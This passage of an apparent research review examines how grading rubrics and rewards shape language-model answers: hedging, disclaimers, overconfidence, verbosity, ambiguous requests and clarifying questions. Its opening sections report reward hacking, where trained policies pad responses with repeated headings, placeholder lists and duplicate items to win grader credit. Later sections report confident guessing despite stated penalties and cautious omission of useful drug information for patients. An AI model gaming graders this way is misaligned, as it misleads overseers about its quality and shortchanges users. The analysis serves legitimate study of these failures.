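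Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model on a hard medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. On a science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit.

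Dropping half of the criteria barely changed the peak scores but reduced the later decline. It raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because no near-duplicate remained to reward the same shortcut.

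The medical gain may be chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained a mid-sized medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gain is larger, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Randomly removing criteria should not change what a writer who follows the inclusion rule includes. If each criterion counts half the time, every item's expected value falls by half, and the training algorithm cancels this factor when it rescales the scores within each group. But random removal does change how reliably training rewards each item. Suppose two responses each lead their group by four points, one because of a single criterion worth four and the other because of four criteria worth one each. When each criterion counts half the time, both lead by two points on average, but the first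 response's lead disappears half the time and the second's only one time in sixteen. The variance of the lead is 4 for the first and 1 for the second.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They present this as an intuition. The cancellation is only approximate, because the scale of the scores also depends on which criteria remain. The idea fits Shan and Shao's description of rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters. It also suggests that the late decline came from training on a fixed target, since dropout makes the grader less predictable and a pure hedge would have stayed the same.

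### Both a hedge and exploitation

Coverage rubrics come close to meeting the first two premises of the hedge argument. The policy has no access to the criteria, many of them are hard to guess, and extra text barely lowers the score. Under these conditions, including doubtful material is the best way to score well. FORK increased the penalty for extra text during training and responses became much shorter, but this result can't show that the policy was hedging.

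The same near-zero penalty turns much of the hedging into exploitation. Adding an item with some chance of counting is a hedge, but it also exploits the grader when the item's expected points don't make up for the time it takes to read. If the judges without rubrics are a fair guide to readers, the trained medical policies included many such items.

Some of what the policies learned exploited the grader without hedging. Giving both medical names for an elbow injury twice doesn't help any parent, and credit for a claim that the response never made is a marking error. Other text looks more like habit. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, a model trained for coverage answers someone who asked whether allergies cause coughing, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then starts again, more than once. The later passes add a few new items, such as the drug montelukast, that could meet further criteria.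 They also keep recommending the same three antihistamines, but repeating them can't cover a need that the first mention missed.

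## Caveats and the model's uncertainty about the facts

Policies trained on coverage rubrics quickly learn to add safety disclaimers. "This is not medical advice" fits almost any medical answer and doesn't show the reader which claims might be wrong. A caveat like "I think the limit is eight tablets a day, but check the packet" casts doubt on one specific number. To write it, the writer has to judge how likely that number is to be wrong, which the general disclaimer doesn't require.

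If caveats reflect real doubt, they should appear more often on answers the model gets wrong. If a model adds them in case a grader wants them, they should depend on the topic and audience, its main clues to the grading criteria, and appear equally often on right and wrong answers. Testing this requires comparing answers on the same topic, because models make more mistakes on some topics than on others. Even then, the comparison can't distinguish caveats added because the grader's wishes are unclear from a learned habit, such as attaching a disclaimer to anything medical, whoever is grading.

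### The insurance argument

Suppose a caveat lowers the score by 0.02 points each time it appears, and a grader deducts 5 points when a response needs the caveat but lacks it. If one response in a hundred needs it, always including it loses 20 points over 1,000 responses, and never including it loses 50. Always including it is better, even though 990 of the 1,000 caveats are unnecessary. In the inclusion rule, w is 5 and c is 0.02, so the caveat is worth adding whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 0.4%.

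A writer who can recognise risky topics does better still. If 200 of the prompts concern medicines and all ten needed warnings fall among them, warning only on those 200 loses 4 points. The insurance account therefore predicts many caveats on risky topics, even on questions the model can answer well. It also requires that each caveat lower the score only slightly. If each one lowered it by 0.1 points, adding a caveat to every answer would lose 100 points, twice as many as never adding one.

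### Disclaimers in current models

One way to run the test is to keep the facts of a case the same and change who is asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. A language model then checked each answer for advice to consult a professional and for a statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Answers to patients and relatives recommended a professional 95% of the time, compared with 66% for clinicians. The "not a doctor" statement appeared in 14% and 6%. Models differed widely:

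| Model | "Consult a professional", to clinicians | To patients | "Not a doctor", to clinicians | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 86% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 94% | 20% | 62% |

A model's knowledge of depression presumably doesn't depend on who asks, so uncertainty about the facts can't explain most of these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly as if it were hedging for the reader's benefit, since a psychiatrist asking what to prescribe rarely needs to be told to see one. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended seeing a professional to almost everyone, which looks more like a habit.

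Much of this advice was probably right, because someone with anorexia or a first episode of schizophrenia should usually see a professional. These rates therefore don't measure excess. They are also uncertain, because human coders found the advice in 74% of a validation sample and the language model found it in 85%. Some caveats were plainly informative. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that it wasn't a first choice.

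Caution could also lead models to leave out information. When asked simply what to do about binge-eating disorder, models named the only drug US regulators have approved for it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients.

Explicit disclaimers of competence have become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Bad medical advice did not become less dangerous in those years, so the decline probably reflects changes in training. The early disclaimers also did not closely match the risk of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its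 answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a missing warning can do serious harm.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on medical images wrote fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This doesn't show that any one model adds a disclaimer when it is unsure, because the correlation is across models, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers. Recent models also omit disclaimers that would earn points. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, the median model met only 8.3% of the rubric items that rewarded them.

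*Wrong with Confidence* measured warnings and expressions of doubt in the same five models. On 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, about 91% of answers contained a caveat when the user gave no identity. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher did not significantly change that. A warning is arguably part of the answer to such a question, so the high rate is weak evidence that the models warn too much. On ordinary factual questions, the models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong, but still in only 24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones.

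### General warnings and firm claims

A model can state a wrong dose with no sign of doubt and then recommend seeing a doctor in the same answer. It only has to recognise the topic to add the recommendation. Expressing doubt about the dose is harder because the model has to estimate its own chance of error, and it may lose points for expressing that doubt.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for that loss in four sets of preference data. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so raters slightly disfavored them. A reward model trained on the same data penalized them much more strongly. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and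 expressions of uncertainty means that the plain statement is preferred more than 99% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the difference between complete responses may be smaller.

If graders behave like this reward model, expressing doubt lowers a response's score, so the insurance argument doesn't apply to caveats about uncertainty. Consistent with this, models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty before training on human preferences, and the reverse afterwards. The shift hurts readers, who tend to rely on statements that express no doubt. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with "I'm certain".

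Tests that mark answers right or wrong also encourage guessing. A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly averages 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it writes "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that abstaining is never the best response to such a grader. This holds even when the model is unsure which answer the grader accepts, because all such graders give no points for abstaining. Of the evaluations they reviewed from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

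However, a right-or-wrong grader does not have to penalise "I think it's Nouakchott" if Nouakchott is correct. The proof explains why models guess, but the bias against uncertain wording is a better explanation for why they sound confident when they do.

Firm wording may also have become a habit that is hard to drop. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), two models' scores fell by about 26% when they were told to write "may" or "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly, although the instruction didn't limit length or depth. The paper attributes the drop to training, which it says tied the models' factual knowledge to assertive phrasing. Graders who mark down hedged wording could account for some of the drop.

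### When the prompt states the penalty

A writer who hedges against large penalties should become more cautious when the prompt announces one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. They allowed the models to answer "I don't know", announced a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score.

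If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 100, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points, when it could have scored zero by never answering.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and the same colleagues gave 4,326 obscure factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more when abstaining earned more. But when it earned 75% or 90% of full credit, equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

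The questions were different, so the newer models may not be more responsive to penalties in general. Failing to abstain also doesn't prove that a model ignored the penalty. It may have weighed the penalty correctly but wrongly estimated a 99% chance of being right, though its firm answer is a poor hedge in either case.

In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would reject it. If each error had lost a point, however, the safeguard would have raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

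### Longer answers when the model doesn't know

Doubt can also lengthen an answer without producing a caveat. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, called this "verbosity compensation", which means using more words than the meaning needs despite an instruction to be concise. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, asked for a single phrase if possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. By this strict standard, GPT-4o was verbose on an average of 29% of questions across five data sets.

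The accuracy comparison measured how much of the correct answer each response contained. On average, verbose responses contained 12 percentage points less of it, even though a longer response has more chances to include the right words.

The researchers measured uncertainty in three open models using perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote. They couldn't see the probabilities of the fourth model, which was closed, so they sampled several of its answers to the same question and measured how much the answers disagreed. In all four models, uncertainty rose with response length.

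Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the first token. If a model has learned that a data set has 3,029 entries, it gives most of its probability to the start of that number. If it hasn't, the probability is spread over many tokens, and a safe, uninformative one, such as a word from the question, can be the most likely. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. They based this account on a close look at individual examples and did not test it by changing the probabilities.

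Studies of newer models have found similar patterns on other tasks. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, the ten best models wrote longer responses to problems they failed than to those they solved. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven models that read both images and text, and sorted each model's replies separately into fifths by length. When evidence about a scene arrived over several turns, accuracy fell steadily from 49% for the shortest replies to 41% for the longest. When the evidence arrived all at once, medium-length replies were the most accurate, at 59%, and the longest were again at 41%. The paper recommends treating an unusually long reply as a sign that the model lacks evidence.

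Such correlations don't show that doubt makes a model write more, because hard questions could cause both long answers and mistakes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found this problem in the reasoning models write before an answer. One model's longer reasoning tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), but the link nearly disappeared when the paper compared reasoning that followed the same plan. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relation between the length of a model's reasoning and its confidence. Both results concern reasoning, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the pattern in final answers.

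Most verbosity compensation doesn't look like a hedge about the grader. The prompt had already asked for a single phrase, and much of the extra text could not have earned credit under any plausible criteria. For example, one model answered a question about the size of a data set with "It is very large". Listing several candidate answers is an exception. Asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model wrote "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Such a list makes sense if the grader only checks whether the right animal appears, but the model's uncertainty was about the story, not the grader's criteria.

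The rest is better explained by the model's uncertainty about the facts, which would produce it even without a grader. But that uncertainty can't explain over-inclusion on easy questions. DeepSeek-v3.2 surely wasn't uncertain that Jupiter is the largest planet, and it still went on to describe the Great Red Spot.

### Rewards for honest doubt

Developers can change the grading so that a model gains by reporting its doubt accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a policy write an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

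reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. A policy that reports its confidence honestly earns p² on average, which increases with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

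A blanket caveat loses points under this reward. A policy that always states 50% confidence averages p − 0.25, where p is the probability that its answer is right. If an answer is 90% likely to be right, the policy averages 0.65, compared with 0.81 for stating 90% confidence.

The squared penalty matters because it can't exceed one point. A penalty based on the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the actual outcome would also reward honest confidence, but it has no limit. With p at 0.6, an honest policy would average −0.07 under the logarithmic penalty, while a policy that deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated zero confidence in it would score zero.

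Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary right-or-wrong training. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, down from 0.37 with ordinary training. On six other data sets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training.

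Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, rewards the decision to abstain instead of a stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ at 10, when it is more than 91% sure. On competition mathematics problems, a small model trained with λ at 0 got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With λ at 1 it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right. With λ at 10 it got 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34%. A penalty can also be too high. On logic puzzles, a model trained with λ at 20 learned to abstain on everything.

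Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on penalties that varied between 0 and 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased this model's abstention by only 8 percentage points, whereas models trained separately at those two penalties differed by 34 points. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the single model. Training had mostly fitted the single model to the average grader, even though each prompt described the actual grader.

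## Answering several readings of an ambiguous request

A model that knows all the relevant facts may still face ambiguity of intent, where a request fits several readings but the user has only one in mind. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" The answer is Aileen Quinn for the 1982 film, Alicia Morton for the 1999 film and Quvenzhané Wallis for the 2014 film.

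Suppose these are the only films the user could mean, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A response earns one point if it names the actress the user wants and loses c points for each film it covers beyond the first. On average, answering only for the 1982 film scores 0.6, covering the two most likely films scores 0.9 − c, and covering all three scores 1 − 2c.

| c | One film | Two films | Three films | Best choice |
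|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Three |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Two |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | One |

Under the inclusion rule, the second film is worth adding when c is below 0.3, and the third when c is below 0.1. If the grader deducts 0.05 per film, but the extra reading lowers the response's value to the user by 0.15 per film, the highest-scoring response includes three films, one more than is best for the user.

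For this question, c is probably small, because "Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014" is only thirteen words long. Without the years, the user would have to look up which actress was in which film.

### When one response can't cover every reading

Covering works for Annie because the user can take one name and ignore the others. That isn't always possible.

Some readings of a request have opposite answers. Suppose someone who takes ibuprofen and levothyroxine asks, "Do I take it with food?" The usual advice is yes for ibuprofen and no for levothyroxine. A response can give both answers if it names the drugs, but blending the answers into "with or without food" is wrong for both. A reply limited to a single yes or no can answer only one reading.

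Other requests call for an action that can't be undone. Suppose a user has two colleagues called Sam and tells an assistant to email Sam the salary list. Emailing both would reach the right Sam but also send the wrong one a confidential file. Here c is larger than the point that covering both readings could gain, so the assistant should ask which Sam the user means.

Code and database queries often have to implement one reading of a request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs its own query. Merging the results doesn't help, because every film that fits the first reading also fits the second. The merged list is the same as the second reading's list, so a user who meant the first gets horror films of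 every budget.

### How benchmarks grade covering answers

Researchers have built several sets of ambiguous questions to test whether systems can find all the readings. For the best known, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions set aside for evaluation had several answers.

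Many of these ambiguities are hard to spot. For example, a reader may not notice that "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two answers: it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, 39% involved an unclear event like this one, while 23% involved an unclear person or thing. Workers who independently listed the answers to the same question often produced different lists, with an average F1 of only 0.61 between them. Other workers then checked and combined the lists. So even a writer who understands a question well can't be sure which readings will be on the grader's list.

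Min and colleagues score a response by the F1 between its answers and the reference list. Whether this favours listing several answers depends on how many readings the reference list includes. The table applies several kinds of grading to the Annie question, using the earlier probabilities and no separate penalty for length.

| Grading | One film | Two films | Three films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the actress the user meant | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
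| F1, if only that actress is on the list | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Precision, if only that actress is on the list | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| F1, if all three actresses are on the list | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

As with the three diagnoses earlier, a grader that only checks whether the answer contains the right string rewards listing every candidate, and scoring by precision penalizes it. But if the reference list includes all three actresses, F1 also rewards naming all of them.

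In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) wanted a paragraph that explains how the answers to an ambiguous question relate. For "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" a good response mentions the revolution that replaced one ruler with another. They started from Min and colleagues' ambiguous questions, which had up to 46 readings, and dropped questions with more than six. Covering 46 equally likely readings would rarely make sense, since each would add only about 0.02 points.

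Stelmakh and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. The first checks whether each short answer appears anywhere in the response, so a bare list can get full marks. The second has another model try to answer a specific version of the question for each reading, using the response. A bare list tends to do worse on this test because the model can pick the wrong name from it. Both tests measure recall, so the researchers combined the second with a measure of overlap with human-written answers, which penalises extra text.

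One system they tested returned a Wikipedia passage, averaging 197 words, and another wrote a 63-word answer from such a passage. The full passage contained 45.0% of the short answers and the written answer 33.6%, but the written answer was slightly ahead on the combined score, 29.2 to 28.1. In blind comparisons on 45 questions, the written answer also did slightly better on overall impression, 41.1% to 37.8%. That is close to a tie, but the extra coverage had not made the long passage more appealing. Covering every reading doesn't require much length. People who had the relevant facts in front of them included 98.4% of the short answers in an average of 65 words.

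Later work has questioned whether a response should cover every reading. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for the system to ask instead.

### What models do without special training

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 of Min and colleagues' questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, nine models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 flagged 15%. But when they asked the models the questions themselves, 80% to 95% of responses gave an answer without refusing or asking anything. No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions.

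They conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't reveal it. They suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards confident, helpful-looking answers. Their results suggest that the models recognised less ambiguity than the headline figures imply. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, at 55% and 30%. Six of the ten models flagged fewer ambiguous questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which should have made more readings visible.

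If models had a general tendency to hedge, we would expect them to mention their doubts about the question more often. These results are therefore weak evidence against such a tendency. They are weak because the study didn't separate answers to one reading from answers that cover several. "Aileen Quinn" and a reply that names all three actresses would both count as "only answered". The labels, which came from a small language model, are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on 0.3%, so at least 99% of its responses should have counted as "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

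Saparina and Lapata provide some of the missing evidence. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, ordinary instructions that asked for an answer without mentioning ambiguity. It never acknowledged that a request was ambiguous. When they sampled ten responses to each request instead of one, the share of valid answers that appeared at least once rose only from 35% to 44% on questions about a passage, and from 21% to 24% on database requests. The instructions allowed only one answer, which discouraged covering several readings, but they didn't specify which reading to use. The model seems to have used much the same one each time.

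### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata then trained this model to write up to five pairs, each with an interpretation and an answer. In one example, a user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" One pair has the answer "Greater Moravia", for the state before Bohemia, and another has "The early Polish state", for the state after it.

The training data listed valid answers but no interpretations, and the reward depended on how many valid answers a request had:

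- With several valid answers, the reward was recall, or correct answers given / valid answers.
- With one valid answer, the reward was precision, or correct answers given / all answers given.

If the Annie question had three valid answers, a response naming two of them would score 2/3 and a response naming all three would score 1. Adding a fourth, wrong name would not lower the score. If the question had only one valid answer, a response naming three actresses would score at most 1/3.

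The policy can't tell from the prompt which rule its grader applies. Suppose it has found two answers. Both are valid with probability q, and otherwise only the first is. Adding the second answer raises the reward from 1/2 to 1 if both are valid, but cuts it from 1 to 1/2 if only the first is. The policy should give both answers when q is above 1/2.

In the original data, only 11% of the questions about passages and 30% of the database requests were ambiguous, so a policy that couldn't tell which requests were ambiguous would do best to give one answer. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until three-quarters of the training data was ambiguous, which makes listing several answers the better choice for such a policy. They also trained models on the original mix for comparison. "Full coverage" is the share of ambiguous requests for which the model found every valid answer, and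 precision is measured on unambiguous requests.

| Training mix | Passages: full coverage | Passages: precision | Databases: full coverage | Databases: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 82.1% | 9.2% | 81.7% |
| Three-quarters ambiguous | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Changing the mix had the effect the calculation predicts, although the test requests stayed the same. Saparina and Lapata's explanation is instead that unambiguous examples are easier, so they dominate training when they are common. For the questions about passages, they also reached the new mix by removing unambiguous examples instead of repeating ambiguous ones. Full coverage was then 59.4%, so the proportion seems to matter more than the repetition. This result fits both explanations, because removing easy examples also makes them less dominant.

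On unambiguous questions about passages, fewer than half of the trained model's answers were correct. The untrained model, given the same instructions to list possible readings, did no better, at 40.6%. Training on the original mix removed most of these extra answers, while the new mix left them in place. On database requests, the trained model was much better at telling when one answer was enough, perhaps because running a query shows more clearly whether it is right.

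GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the database requests. When told to list every reading, they achieved full coverage on only 8% to 16% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 74.1% for the trained model. This comparison slightly favors the small trained model, which had trained on similar requests. On a second set of database requests, which it had not trained on, it achieved full coverage on 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for a much larger Qwen3 model without the training. A capable model may therefore omit a reading because it didn't notice it, even when told to list them all.

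The trained model's lists also contained near-duplicates. For the request about horror films and thrillers, four of its five interpretations expressed the same condition in slightly different code. The recall reward doesn't penalise these duplicates, even though they can't cover anything else the user might have meant. Human judges found that about nine in ten interpretations fitted their answers, but Saparina and Lapata didn't test whether users prefer these lists to a single answer.

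### How people answer when the goal is unclear

People also give more information than a question asks for, and experiments show that they do so selectively. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark in which researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth [about 750 ml] of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Merchants often gave the exact price if the caller had begun with "I want to buy some bourbon", but were more likely to say just yes or no if the caller had begun with "I've got $5 to spend". They tended to leave out the extra information once they knew why the caller was asking, as we would expect if it were a hedge against not knowing what the caller needed.

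Hawkins and colleagues model an answerer who considers each goal the asker might have:

P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(g | q) × P_g(w | q, a)

Here a is the answer, q is the question, w is the true state of affairs, and g is a possible goal, with the sum running over goals. P(g | q) is the probability that someone who asks q has goal g, and the last term measures how well the answer conveys the facts that matter for that goal. P(a) can be lower for answers that take more effort. As in the Annie example, an answer gets credit for each thing the asker might want, in proportion to its probability. In a simulation of the phone calls, the probability of answering with the exact price was 0.18 when the caller opened by mentioning bourbon and 0.11 when the caller opened by mentioning $5. A plain yes or no was the most likely answer in both cases.

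The answerer can also infer the goal from the asker's choice of question, which can rule out some readings and leave fewer to cover. Hawkins and colleagues tested this in a game with a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale behind four gates. The asker wanted to find one of them but could ask only about a "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer could reveal only one gate. When the question was about a dog, most answerers revealed the poodle, since someone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. Predictions from a model of this inference correlated at 0.95 with people's answers, compared with 0.80 for a version that used only the question's literal meaning.

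Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) compared how people and language models answer questions in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. In one scenario, a customer asks "Do you have iced tea?" at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Most people who typed a reply offered an alternative, usually iced coffee. In a second experiment, each scenario had two versions with the same options but a different purpose behind the question, and people changed which option they mentioned to suit the purpose. The table shows how often people and a 2022 version of GPT-3 gave three kinds of reply in that experiment. Most of the remaining replies offered a different selection of options.

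| Who replied | Only the most useful option | Every option | No option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3 | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, given an explanation of how to choose | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, given an example of a short reply | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Explaining what would be useful to the asker hardly reduced GPT-3's complete lists, while one example of a short reply eliminated them. If GPT-3 had been hedging because it was unsure what the asker needed, the explanation should have had more effect. Its lists look more like a default format, which an example can easily replace.

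Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may also have listed less because they had to type every word and couldn't copy and paste. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model that includes a penalty for each item. In a simplified version from Linglib, an online library of formal models of language, a plain "no" is worth 3.4 points to the customer before the penalty, mentioning iced coffee 5.6, and listing all three drinks 7.1. A penalty of about one point per drink best fits people's replies. Mentioning only iced coffee then scores 4.6, compared with 4.1 for the full list and 3.4 for "no". If the penalty were less than about 0.8 points per drink, the full list would score highest.

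## Asking a clarifying question instead

The café's staff could also have asked the customer who wanted iced tea a question, such as "Would anything cold do?" A question delays the answer and takes some of the customer's time, but it can make a list of drinks unnecessary. The argument for hedging depends on the model having no such option, or none with smaller drawbacks than the extra text.

### What a reply is worth

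Asking a question has a value of information, just as learning the grading criteria did. Suppose a question could bring various replies m, and a response a scores U(a). The value of asking is then

VoI = Σ P(m) × max E[U(a) | m] − max E[U(a)]

Each maximum runs over the responses the writer could give. The first term is the average score of a writer who hears the reply and then picks the best response. The second is the score of the best response without asking. If asking lowers the score by q points, the writer should ask when VoI is greater than q.

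In the Annie example, the three films had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each film beyond the first lowered the score by c points. A writer who asks "Which film?" can then name one actress and score 1 − q.

| c | Best response without asking | Its score | Ask if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three films | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | All three films | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | Two films | 0.75 | 0.25 |
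| 0.35 | One film | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A clarifying question is less useful when the grader barely penalises extra text. In the ten-item example, knowing the criteria did not improve the score when extra items carried no penalty. A lenient grader therefore favours over-inclusion both because answers that cover many possible criteria score well and because asking first can add little to that score.

A clarifying question may be the best response for the user even when another response would score higher with the grader. Suppose, as before, that each extra film lowers a response's score by 0.05 with the grader and 0.15 with the user, and that asking a question lowers it by 0.15 with both. With the grader, covering all three films then scores 0.90 and asking scores 0.85. With the user, asking also scores 0.85, but the best response without a question scores only 0.75.

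A question can be useful even if the answer leaves some uncertainty. After asking "Do you mean the 1982 film?", the writer names one actress if the reply is yes and the other two if it is no. With c at 0.05, the average score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 before any deduction for asking, so the question adds 0.08. That is nearly as much as asking which film would add, and the user only has to say yes or no.

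### Less uncertainty, same answer

A clarifying question can't lower the model's best expected score, apart from the burden of asking it, because the model can ignore the answer. It raises the score only if some answer would change the response. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard results to criticise systems that choose whichever question most reduces uncertainty about the user.

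Researchers usually use bits to measure how much uncertainty a question removes. Asking which film the user means removes about 1.3 bits. Asking why the user wants to know would remove 2 bits if there were four equally likely reasons. But if the reason doesn't help identify the film, the writer gives the same response whatever the user replies, and the question wastes the user's time.

A small amount of uncertainty can also justify a question. Suppose the assistant with the salary list is 95% sure which Sam should receive it. Sending it to the right Sam earns one point, and sending it to the wrong one loses 50. Sending it without asking averages −1.55 points, so the best alternative to asking is to send nothing and score zero. Asking first raises the score from zero to one, although the answer removes only 0.29 bits of uncertainty.

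### Estimating the value during a conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, uses a language model to make this calculation while the conversation is going on, and it requires no training. For ambiguous questions, it repeats four steps at each turn:

1. The model proposes five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR scales the ratings so that they add up to one and treats them as probabilities.
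2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each of the five possible users. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates a reply from each possible user, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that. The weighted average is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR subtracts the costs and takes the better option.

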